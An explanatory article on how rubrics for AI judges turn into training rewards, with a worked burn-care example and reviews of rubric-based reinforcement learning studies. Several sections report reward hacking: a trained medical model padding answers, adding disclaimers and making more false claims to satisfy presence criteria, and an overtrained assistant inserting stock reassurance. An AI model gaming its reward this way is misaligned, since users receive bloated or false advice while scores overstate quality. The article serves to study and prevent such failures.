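# How Rubric Design Shapes What AI Judges Reward and Reinforce

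## What a rubric is and how a judge's score becomes a training signal

A rubric is a set of written instructions for scoring work. It lists criteria, each naming one property to look for, and may also include descriptions of the score levels and weights that set how much each criterion counts. Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to mark essays. AI developers adopted them to grade text that has no single right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of this work by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that a scorer can check one by one and a second scorer can recheck.

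The scorer is now often an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Developers first used such judges to rank finished systems, and now also use their scores for training. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final number or run the code. Nobody can write such a program for medical advice or a short story, so developers use a rubric and an AI judge instead. The model in training, whose answers the judge scores, shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly.

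### An essay rubric and a judging prompt

The College Board's *AP English Language and Composition Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary* (2025) contains a complete rubric from an American secondary-school exam. Students read a remark by the poet Amanda Gorman about optimism and pessimism and argue how far it is valid. The essay can earn six points in three rows:

- Thesis, 0 or 1 point, for taking a position that someone could dispute.
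- Evidence and commentary, 0 to 4 points, with a description for each level. A student moves from 3 to 4 by explaining consistently, and not just some of the time, how the evidence supports the argument.
- Sophistication, 0 or 1 point, for a complex understanding of the question or a consistently vivid and persuasive style.

The rubric's point ranges serve as weights, with evidence and commentary carrying four of the six points. Decision rules for difficult cases follow the level descriptions. Stating that the world contains both optimists and pessimists earns no thesis point, because it is an obvious fact. The sophistication point requires complexity that is part of the argument, not just a passing phrase. Three marked essays show how the rules apply. One earns all six points despite spelling "optimism" several different ways, because grammatical and mechanical errors block only the fourth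 evidence point, and only when they interfere with communication.

In analytic scoring, examiners score each criterion separately and may then combine the scores. In holistic scoring, they give one score for overall quality. The definition of holistic scoring in Haswell and Elliot's *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (2019) also requires two or more people to rate each essay independently, a condition that most uses of the term in AI have dropped. Chen and colleagues name a third form for AI work, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

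A judging prompt can be much shorter. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives its judge a user's question, an answer and a five-point scale. The answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for usefully answering its basic elements, a fourth for being direct, comprehensive and well organised in the style of an AI assistant, and a fifth for being expert and closely tailored, with nothing irrelevant. The judge justifies the score in up to 100 words, then gives the total.

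Yuan and colleagues call the five criteria additive, though they read more like successive levels of one scale, and the output is a single overall score. The prompt has no decision rules, no marked examples, and no mention of whether the answer is true. The closest it comes is "expert knowledge", at the top level. A human examiner would probably use common sense and consider truth anyway, and a capable AI judge may do so too, but the wording doesn't require it.

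### Reliability, validity and what threatens them

Reliability is the consistency of scores. If one examiner gives an essay a 2 and another gives it a 5, the score depends heavily on who read it. Agreement between independent scorers is called interrater reliability, and it dominated the study of essay marking for most of the twentieth century. Huot recounts in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* that critics were calling essay tests unreliable by 1912, and that the College Board dropped them in 1941. One remedy was to combine several scorers' marks. Haswell and Elliot describe a scheme that began in Devon, England, in 1940, in which four teachers independently gave each of some 2,500 essays a quick mark and the examiner averaged the four, so that one teacher's unusually harsh mark counted for only a quarter of the result.

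A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. That intended quality, such as writing ability or, for an AI assistant, helpfulness, is called the construct. Huot quotes the standard view that reliability is a "necessary but insufficient condition for validity", and his history of writing tests includes a clear example. In the 1950s and 1960s, many American writing tests consisted of multiple-choice questions on grammar, usage and mechanics. Any two scorers with the same answer key would agree on every paper, but English teachers protested because students could take a writing test without writing anything.

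Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, divided threats to validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test misses important parts of the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. For example, a writing test might not ask students to compose an argument. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something outside the construct, as when neat handwriting raises a mark for reasoning. AI judges have their own sources of such variance, and Wolfe lists preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position in the prompt, and for answers that the judge itself wrote.

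Halo is a related fault, in which a general impression or one salient trait influences the scores on separate criteria. An examiner who enjoys a vivid opening paragraph may find the evidence stronger than it is. The effect is hard to see under holistic scoring, and under analytic scoring it produces scores that look separate but partly repeat one another.

Consistency gives no protection here. An AI judge that adds half a point for every extra paragraph, every time, is perfectly reliable about it.

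### Three routes from judgment to training

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the earliest of the three routes in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without paying people to label harmful answers, so they wrote a separate set of 16 short principles for each of the two training stages. In the first stage, a model used a principle to criticise and rewrite its own answers to hostile prompts, and the researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. They admit that they picked the principles for this stage "in an ad hoc manner for research purposes".

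The next stage was reinforcement learning. A second model compared two candidate answers in a conversation using one principle, drawn at random from the set written for this stage. One such principle was to choose the less harmful answer, the one more typical of a wise and friendly person. The probabilities the model assigned to the two answers became the label for that pair. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and used them to train a preference model, a network that predicts how favourably the labellers would judge a new answer. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to produce answers with higher predicted scores. The written principles therefore influenced the assistant indirectly, through the labels and then through the network that generalised from them. Wolfe regards the list of principles as basically a rubric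 for safety.

In self-rewarded training, the model judges its own answers. In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, the model writes four answers to a question, scores each one three times with the five-point prompt, and averages the scores. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless they tie. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and the updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round. Training uses only the ranking within each pair, so a pair separated by a third of a point counts the same as one separated by four points.

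Most recent research uses rubric-based reinforcement learning, where rubric scores from an AI judge serve directly as the reward, the number that training tries to raise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave every question its own rubric, which a strong language model wrote from a reference answer. One question concerns the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. Its rubric gives weight 5 to the right formula, 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, 4 to explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first, and smaller weights to showing the calculation, using the patient's data and interpreting one of the readings. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, judged them. Models trained this way did better than models trained on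 a bare 1-to-10 rating.

The bicarbonate rubric ends with a criterion, weighted −1, for an answer that "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection. A model avoids the penalty by mentioning those risks, which makes this a presence criterion. An answer meets a presence criterion by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and an absence criterion by avoiding a fault, such as a false claim or padding. The sign of the weight does not determine which kind a criterion is.

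### From ticks to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the reward that handles both signs. Their judge receives the question, the answer and the full list of criteria, and returns a short explanation and a true or false for each criterion. If a criterion has several parts, all of them must hold. If a criterion names something bad, the judge still reports only whether the bad thing is there, and the arithmetic turns it into a loss. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

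$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns the weight of every desirable property it has and every undesirable property it lacks, and the division puts the result between 0 and 1. The bars around $w_k$ mean that the formula ignores the minus sign. Without them, the denominator for the bicarbonate rubric would be 21, and an answer with everything right would earn 22 out of 21. Gunjal and colleagues avoided the problem by rewording negative criteria as positive ones ("avoids misinformation"), so that every weight is above zero.

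The two wordings are equivalent under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, provided that the judge answers them consistently. Under other scoring rules, the choice of wording can change the score. *PRBench* (2025) is a set of expert-written rubrics for professional questions, with weights from −10 to 10. Its raw average falls when a rubric writer rewords a positive criterion as a negative one, which is partly why the benchmark added a normalised score.

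### From a reward to an advantage

A reward of 0.6 does not by itself tell the training algorithm whether to encourage an answer. On an easy question 0.6 may be poor and on a hard one excellent. The common solution is group relative policy optimisation, which both Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues used. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each with the rest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ as

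$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, a positive advantage marks an answer that scored above the group's mean and a negative advantage one that scored below it. Training makes the former kind of answer more probable and the latter less so. Two brakes limit each step: a cap on how much credit the algorithm gives for changing an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

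According to the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the algorithm assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer. It therefore can't credit the good sentences separately from the bad ones.

### A worked example: treating a mild burn

Suppose someone asks how to treat a mild burn. The rubric has four criteria whose weights add up to 8, and the model in training writes four answers.

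| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cool running water | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Warns against ice | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Uses clear language | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| **Advantage** | | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

Answer B earns 3 + 1 = 4 points out of 8, hence 0.5. The mean of the four rewards is 0.5625 and their standard deviation is 0.3125, so B's advantage is (0.5 − 0.5625) / 0.3125 = −0.2. (This standard deviation divides by the number of answers, 4. Some programs divide by 3, which shrinks the outer advantages to about 1.2 and changes no sign.)

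Training will push the model towards A and away from D, as it should, but its effects on B and C are less desirable. It slightly discourages B, which contains the most important piece of advice, and slightly encourages C, which never mentions water, because two criteria of weight 2 together outweigh one of weight 3. B's advantage also depends on the other answers in the group. If the group contained only B and D, B's reward would still be 0.5, but its advantage would be +1.

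If we remove "uses clear language", the weights add up to 7 and the rewards become 1.0, 0.43, 0.57 and 0, but the advantages are still 1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −1.4. All four answers passed the criterion, so removing it shifts and stretches every reward in the same way, and the formula cancels any shift or stretch that the whole group shares. The criterion would affect the advantages if some answers in a group were clear and others weren't, which is a reason to think before deleting it.

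If answer A also said that butter helps a burn heal, which is false, its reward would stay at 1.0 and its advantage at 1.4, because no criterion covers that claim. Every token in the answer shares that advantage, so the update would make the butter sentence more probable along with the advice about water. In Messick's terms, the rubric underrepresents its construct, because good advice on burns avoids false claims and the four criteria leave that out.

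An absence criterion can lower a faulty answer's score and still leave it the highest in the group. Suppose we add "contains a false statement about burn care" to the rubric with a weight of −2. A's reward drops to 0.8, but B, C and D, which avoid the fault, score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. A still has an advantage of about 1.1, so training still reinforces its advice about butter. In this group, the penalty would have to be nearly 5, more than any other weight in the rubric, to make A's advantage negative.

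The judge's errors affect the training signal through the same arithmetic. Under the original rubric, if B were long and confident, the judge might be swayed into ticking "says when to see a doctor" even though B doesn't say it. This error is halo, and it adds construct-irrelevant variance. B's reward would rise to 0.75 and its advantage would go from −0.2 to about 0.4, so training would encourage B instead of mildly discouraging it. C's advantage would fall from 0.2 to 0, though its text is unchanged.

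### Why an error in a mark becomes a habit in a model

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's bias, and random noise. An examiner's mark could be modeled the same way, but the examiner is marking work that is already finished. An examiner who favors long essays gives some students a mark or two more than they deserve, which is unfair to the others but doesn't change the essays. Students do learn from one year to the next what examiners like, and the College Board's warnings against stock openings such as "In a world where" may well be a response to that. But this process is slow, and each student goes through it only a few times.

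Training repeats the cycle of answering, grading and updating many times. After each batch, the model becomes slightly more likely to give answers like those that scored well, and the updated model answers the next batch. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues used 12,519 questions, with 16 answers to each and five passes through the set, which comes to about a million graded answers.

This treatment affects the three terms differently. Noise raises the score of one answer today and another tomorrow, so much of it cancels over many groups, as it did among the four teachers in Devon. Some noise remains, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps. Four answers with rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 get advantages of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the top one is reinforced as strongly as answer A was for being right about everything. Uniform severity cancels completely. An examiner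 who takes a tenth off every answer could keep a student out of university, but a judge that does the same leaves the advantages unchanged, as the criterion about clear language did.

A judge's bias towards a feature still affects training when some answers in a group have the feature and others lack it. The answers with the feature get a slightly higher advantage, so the model produces it more often, the judge rewards it more often, and the effect accumulates in one direction. Once every answer has the feature, it stops affecting the advantages, but the model has already learned to write that way and nothing in the reward removes the habit. If the feature comes in degrees, like length, the judge can always prefer a longer answer, so the growth can continue. Leaving a fault out of the rubric has a similar effect when that fault tends to occur alongside something that earns points, as false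 claims may in answers with a lot of detail.

Researchers call it reward hacking when the training score rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse. The training score alone cannot show this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore also grades the same answers with a stronger judge from a different model family, kept out of training, and checks whether that judge's score keeps pace. A gap between the two scores that widens during training is a warning sign, but a constant gap means little, since one judge may simply be stricter.

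Bai and colleagues had already seen a case of this in 2022. When they trained their assistant for too long, it replied too harshly to harmful requests or added reassurance to most of those replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A judge would have had good reason to prefer that sentence in a single reply to someone in distress, but the assistant also used it with a person who had asked whether white people are superior to other races. Bai and colleagues reworded some of the written principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and after reading the new answers, they thought the behaviour had improved.

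## Deciding what the score should measure

A rubric writer has to decide what a score should mean before writing any criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) uses a four-level scheme from the social sciences to describe how a concept is turned into scores. The first level is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "helpful". The second is the systematised concept, the exact definition the writer adopts. The third is the measure, here the rubric and the judge's procedure, and the fourth is the scores. Part of the meaning can be lost at each step. The definition may leave out a meaning that users care about, and the criteria may leave out part of the definition, often because it is hard to write as a criterion that a judge can check.

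Writers who skip the second level end up with a word that each scorer reads differently. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers had asked AI judges to rate the "fluency" of news summaries in the SummEval benchmark. For the benchmark's human annotators, fluency meant that individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One prompt for AI judges defined fluency by grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. Another kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. A third gave no definition.

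What the score should measure also depends on how it will be used. *Moving Beyond Holistic Scoring Through Validity Inquiry* (O'Neill, 2024) describes William Smith's study of the essays used to place new students in courses at the University of Pittsburgh, where he directed testing for the writing programme. In ordinary holistic scoring, readers compare essays with one another, so the meaning of each score depends on the set of essays. In placement, each score stands for a course, and the reader has to decide which one would suit the student. Two readers who disagree can't settle on a score in between, because there is no course halfway between basic writing and the standard one. O'Neill quotes the assessment scholar Pamela Moss, who holds that validation begins with "a clear statement of both the purpose and the intended interpretation" of the scores.

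For the burn rubric in the previous section, such a statement might be "A high score means an adult with no medical training could use this answer to treat a mild burn at home without making it worse, and would know when home treatment is not enough." The phrase "without making it worse" rules out the false advice that the four criteria do not penalize.

### What readers reward when nobody instructs them

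*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), the classic study of what graders value, deliberately did not define what the grades should measure. Fifty-three distinguished readers from six fields (English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives) sorted 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades by their own standards. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

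Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. More than half of the variability in grades was random or peculiar to single readers. The rest contained substantial agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought". Haswell's *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor.

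Telling readers to grade for general merit therefore left each of them to decide what to measure. An AI judge asked for an overall score has to do the same. It may do so more consistently than 53 people would, but the designer still won't know whether the score mainly reflects ideas or flavor.

Diederich later built a scoring scale from these factors. Readers marked eight criteria from one to five, and the marks were weighted and added up. Researchers used the scale for more than two decades. Factor analysis, however, keeps only the preferences that groups of readers share and treats a lone reader's as noise. If only one of the 53 readers had checked the essays' facts, the results would not have shown it.

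### Values that scoring guides leave out

Bob Broad, a scholar of writing assessment, looked for the values that such a reduction discards. In *Textual Criteria*, a chapter of his 2003 book *What We Really Value*, he analysed 27 transcripts of instructors in a first-year English programme discussing which student work should pass. He found 89 kinds of criteria. Of these, 46 concerned the text, 22 concerned its context (such as a student's progress or the goals of the course), and 21 concerned other factors (such as relations among the evaluators). For contrast, he cites the scoring guide for an Illinois state writing test, which had five categories: focus, support, organization, conventions and integration.

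Broad divides criteria about the text into features and qualities. A reader can usually point to a feature, such as a spelling mistake or a piece of dialogue, and can assess some features, such as length, "without reading a single word". A quality, such as significance, emerges only from engaged reading. Features are easier to write down as criteria, so a rubric writer who wants items that can be checked will tend to choose them.

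One disagreement in the transcripts shows how a feature can stand in for a quality. The instructors wanted essays in which the writer had discovered something. The essay "Pops" ended by stating how important the experience had been, and several instructors complained that the significance was tacked on. That ending would have earned full credit under a presence criterion such as "explains why the experience mattered."

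The 89 criteria describe what the instructors used, which isn't necessarily what they should have used. Attendance, late submission and messy appearance all came up. Administrators had told evaluators to judge only the text in front of them, yet the evaluators kept returning to how much the student had revised. In *Contextual Criteria*, the next chapter, Broad observes that scoring guides rarely cover such matters. Some of them probably should be left out, since a mark for writing ability shouldn't depend on attendance. A rubric writer who collects graders' real reasons still has to decide which belong to the construct and which would add construct-irrelevant variance.

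*Instructions for Classroom Dynamic Criteria Mapping* (Broad, 2005) offers a shorter version of Broad's method for a teacher and a class. The method is a form of grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the data rather than choosing them in advance. A designer of an AI rubric could do much the same by showing experts pairs of answers, recording why they prefer one, grouping the reasons, and comparing the groups with the draft rubric. Any reason that the draft doesn't cover may point to a missing criterion.

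### Whether a list of criteria can be complete

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that for many kinds of work, a longer list of criteria would not solve the problem Broad found. His argument concerns divergent tasks, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, which have no single best response. He distinguishes *a quality*, which is one property of a work, from *quality*, which is how good the work is as a whole. An expert can explain a judgment of the whole by citing particular properties, but the properties that matter differ from work to work, and two very different essays can be equally good. Sadler concludes that even assessors who made no mistakes would grade many works differently using preset criteria than they would judging each work as a whole, because a fixed list often misses what is special about a particular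 work.

The argument assumes that a work has some "true" grade that both methods are meant to approximate, and Sadler admits that this begs the question. A defender of rubrics could reply that when the two methods give different grades, the expert's overall impression may be wrong. Diederich's readers were experts of a kind, and they disagreed widely in their overall impressions.

Sadler also names a kind of task to which his objection doesn't apply. If students design a procedure for solving a class of problems, an examiner can test whether it works, how long it takes and whether it handles difficult cases. If nothing else matters, those three criteria fully define "good". A rubric writer can therefore estimate how much a list of criteria will miss by how closely a task resembles this one. A question about the dose of a drug is close, although the answer must also be safe and readable, while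 a short story is far from it. The College Board's sophistication point, which an essay can earn in several quite different ways, is one attempt to leave room for merits that a list can't specify.

### The case for writing criteria down

Haswell reports that Broad and other critics, including Haswell himself in 1998, called the 1961 study seriously reductive. Broad charged that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. The critics also saw it as the source of rubrics that limited both what students wrote and how readers judged it. Sadler notes that students usually receive the criteria before they start, so they can aim at the listed properties and neglect the rest.

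The case for rubrics rests mostly on how inconsistent grading can be without them. If a paper could receive any of seven grades depending on the reader, the student has a fair complaint, and a shared list of criteria is an obvious remedy. According to Sadler, universities moved towards such lists from the mid-1990s to make grading less arbitrary and to show students the grounds for their marks. A student who gets a low mark for evidence and a high one for organisation knows to work on evidence.

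Haswell came to defend Diederich on similar grounds. Diederich meant his scale as a "common vocabulary" that would help teachers resolve their differences, unlike the "blur" of scoring by general impression. Diederich disliked grades and wanted schools to keep folders of evidence about each student's growth. On this reading, later users did the damage by turning the scale into a device for passing and failing papers.

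Broad's transcripts support part of this defence. The instructors disagreed about how much revision should count and never settled the question, which Broad attributes to the programme having no process for recording, negotiating and publicising its criteria. He wants written criteria as much as Diederich did, but he objects to short lists that nobody has checked against practice.

In AI training, shared standards matter more, because one judge applies them to a million answers and a person needs to be able to inspect them. Feedback to the writer matters less, because the model being trained normally receives only a single number. Narrowing can happen even if the model never sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose reward formula appeared in the previous section, showed the model only the user's question, and training still moved it towards whatever the rubric rewarded.

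### A medical model that improved on its rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate two ways a rising training score can mislead. The judge may credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and on scientific questions, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. To study omissions, they focused on a medical run with a fairly accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of criteria.

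After training, the same panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Rating | Original model | Trained model | Change |
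|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria in the 500 rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified. More than half of the presence weight was on specific assertions, such as "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". Lists of items, disclaimers and points of style made up most of the rest. Criteria that required the judge to check whether the answer was true carried only 3.6% of the total weight.

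During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers, which a model can add to any medical answer without knowing more medicine, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance arises because listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Training on such a list rewards a model for adding material, and the trained model's answers nearly tripled in length.

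### How well the omission explanation holds up

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say. They did not test it directly by training a second model on the same rubrics with absence criteria added. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the size of the changes. However, the original model kept its advantage without the rubrics in all four main runs, medical and scientific.

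The fall in correctness may partly reflect longer answers rather than a higher error rate. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the claims in the answers to 200 questions at eight points in training. When answers to a question met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The panel's correctness scale is based on the number of errors, with a 7 for no detectable errors, a 5 for one or two, a 3 for three or four and a 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would therefore get a lower mark. A patient who acts on one of the extra false claims is still worse off.

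The judges without the rubrics still had something close to one, a prompt that named five dimensions and described levels for each. Two of these, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The prompt also told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The 78.4% is therefore a preference under these particular instructions, and others might have produced a smaller number. No doctor chose between the two models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with experts' on single criteria but not on whole answers, and found that the panel agreed with experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

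The result was weaker on a second set of questions, from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Absence criteria hold 22.5% of the weight in those rubrics. The panel without rubrics preferred the original model on 407 (57%) of the 718 questions where neither kind of judging produced a tie. Overall quality, also rated without rubrics, fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the first set. The questions themselves probably made the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker result consistent with HealthBench's better balance of criteria. That balance could affect scores given with the rubrics, but it can't explain the smaller drop in ratings given without them, because the same trained model was used for both sets and it had never trained on HealthBench.

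Model size is another limit. A model with seven billion parameters knows fairly little medicine, so it may have to invent facts when a rubric rewards including more of them. A much stronger model might satisfy the same rubric with true statements, and its answers might lose mainly because they are too long. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but used them to study wrongly credited criteria, not omissions.

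The comparison still shows that the rubrics and the second set of instructions measured different things, whichever preference is correct. Three capable models reversed their preference on the same pairs of answers when their instructions began to emphasise falsehood, padding and drift. Anyone training on the rubrics would want to know that beforehand.

### Measuring coverage before training

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose scores for the rubric itself. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the task and invents five experts with different specialisms. The simulated experts list the objectives that a good response should meet, and each objective $j$ receives a weight $W_j$, with the weights summing to 1. The experts then rate how well each criterion $i$ serves each objective, which gives a number $R_{ij}$ between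 0 and 1. Let $M$ be the number of criteria and $s_i$ the share of the rubric's total weight that criterion $i$ holds. Two of the scores are

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \max_j R_{ij}, \qquad \text{representativeness} = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(W \,\|\, A)$$

Relevance takes each criterion's best match among the objectives and averages the results, so a criterion that serves no objective lowers the score. In the second formula, $A_j$ is the effective share of the rubric's weight that goes to objective $j$, computed by summing $s_i R_{ij}$ over the criteria and rescaling so that the shares sum to 1. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Representativeness is therefore high when the rubric divides its weight as the experts would, and falls when the rubric underrepresents the construct. A third score,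 contamination, is the share of weight on background or irrelevant matters, which corresponds to construct-irrelevant variance.

The burn rubric shows that a rubric can score well on these measures and still omit objectives that experts care about. Suppose the experts list six objectives and divide 11 points of weight among them: cooling the burn (3), knowing when to see a doctor (2), avoiding harmful remedies (2), saying nothing false (2), leaving out padding (1) and being clear (1). The rubric's four criteria match the first three and the last, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1. If every match is perfect and no criterion serves a second objective, relevance is 1 and contamination is 0, the best possible values. Representativeness is still fairly high at 0.85, even though the rubric gives no weight to avoiding falsehood or padding, which together make up more than a quarter of the experts' weight.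 The separate $A_j$ values tell the designer more, because they are zero for the two missing objectives.

Aich and colleagues found a similar problem with another measure, the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. If $n$ of $N$ experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is $(n - N/2)/(N/2)$, so a criterion that four out of five endorse gets 0.6. They damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways and measured how the scores changed. Deleting half of a rubric's criteria left the average ratio largely unchanged, because the remaining criteria were as essential as before. Merging criteria into compound ones raised a weighted version of relevance, because each merged criterion covers more of the task. A designer who optimized for these averages could end up with a short list of overloaded criteria.

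Asking a model directly what was wrong with a rubric did not work well either. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 56.7% of 540 rubrics and labelled only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound. A statistical classifier using 17 of the quality scores identified the planted fault 75% of the time, but it compared each damaged rubric with its clean original, which the writer of a new rubric doesn't have.

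Like the people who write rubrics, the simulated experts can overlook objectives. They derive their objectives from the task instruction, so any objective that GPT-5.5 doesn't think of is missing from $W$ and can't lower any score. Having real experts look at real answers, as in Broad's method, would help catch these omissions.

### Editing answers to test a rubric

A more direct test is to edit an answer to satisfy a rubric and see what changes. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 105 HealthBench questions, each with a physician-written rubric. Three language models each wrote a rubric for every question. GPT-5.6-Terra answered the questions, then edited each answer as little as possible until it should pass every criterion in the generated rubric. A separate judge scored the answer on the physicians' rubric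 before and after the edits. Transfer is the net number of physicians' criteria that moved from fail to pass, divided by the number that failed at the start. If an answer failed ten of these criteria before the edits and nine after, transfer is 10%.

The best generated rubrics, by Claude Opus 5, achieved 11%. Skalnes and colleagues could not distinguish the gain from zero for the other two models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the reverse test, they edited answers to fail every generated criterion, and the answers then failed 55 to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed before.

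Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are better at detecting deterioration than at guiding improvement. One likely reason is that generated and expert rubrics both include the basics, which a strong model's answers already contain, but differ on what those answers lack. The results of editing answers one criterion at a time fit this explanation. Editing an answer to meet a generated criterion it had failed changed nothing on the expert rubric in 82 to 87% of cases, while editing an answer to fail a criterion it had met changed nothing in only 47 to 57%. However, the test for deterioration is also easier to pass, because an answer edited to fail a whole list of medical criteria will probably be bad by anyone's standard.

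Established measures did not show the difference between the two directions. When Skalnes and colleagues compared the wording of generated and expert criteria and correlated their scores, all three generators got middling results.

The low transfer seems to conflict with other research, including that of Gunjal and colleagues, in which training on generated rubrics raised scores on expert ones. The small model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues also gained on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. The difference may depend on how strong the model is to begin with. A weak model fails many basic criteria that generated and expert rubrics share, so it can improve on both, while GPT-5.6-Terra already meets most of those criteria. If that is right, a generated rubric becomes less useful as a training target as the model improves, and the edit test should use answers from the model that is about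 to be trained. The test also treats the expert rubric as the standard, but an expert rubric can have omissions too.

### Generic and task-specific criteria

Skalnes and colleagues contrast generic and task-specific criteria for medical content. A generic criterion, which applies to every question, might require an answer to "include all relevant clinical facts". A task-specific one might require the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kilograms. The generic criterion covers everything in principle, but the judge has to supply the facts and decide which are relevant, in effect completing the rubric. The task-specific criterion gives the judge something definite to check, but covers only what its writer foresaw. It is also expensive, because experts have to write a new list for every question.

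A rubric can also be a compromise between generic and task-specific. Skalnes and colleagues mention a project that grouped HealthBench's many criteria into 29 shared ones and used those as a training reward. The next section covers training results for generic and task-specific rubrics, because those results also depend on how the judge combines its scores.

For coverage alone, presence criteria work better when they are written for each task, because the facts an answer should contain vary with the question. Many faults are the same across questions, such as false claims, padding, invented sources and advice that ignores what the user said. A designer can write absence criteria for these once and add them to every rubric, without predicting which false claim a model will make.

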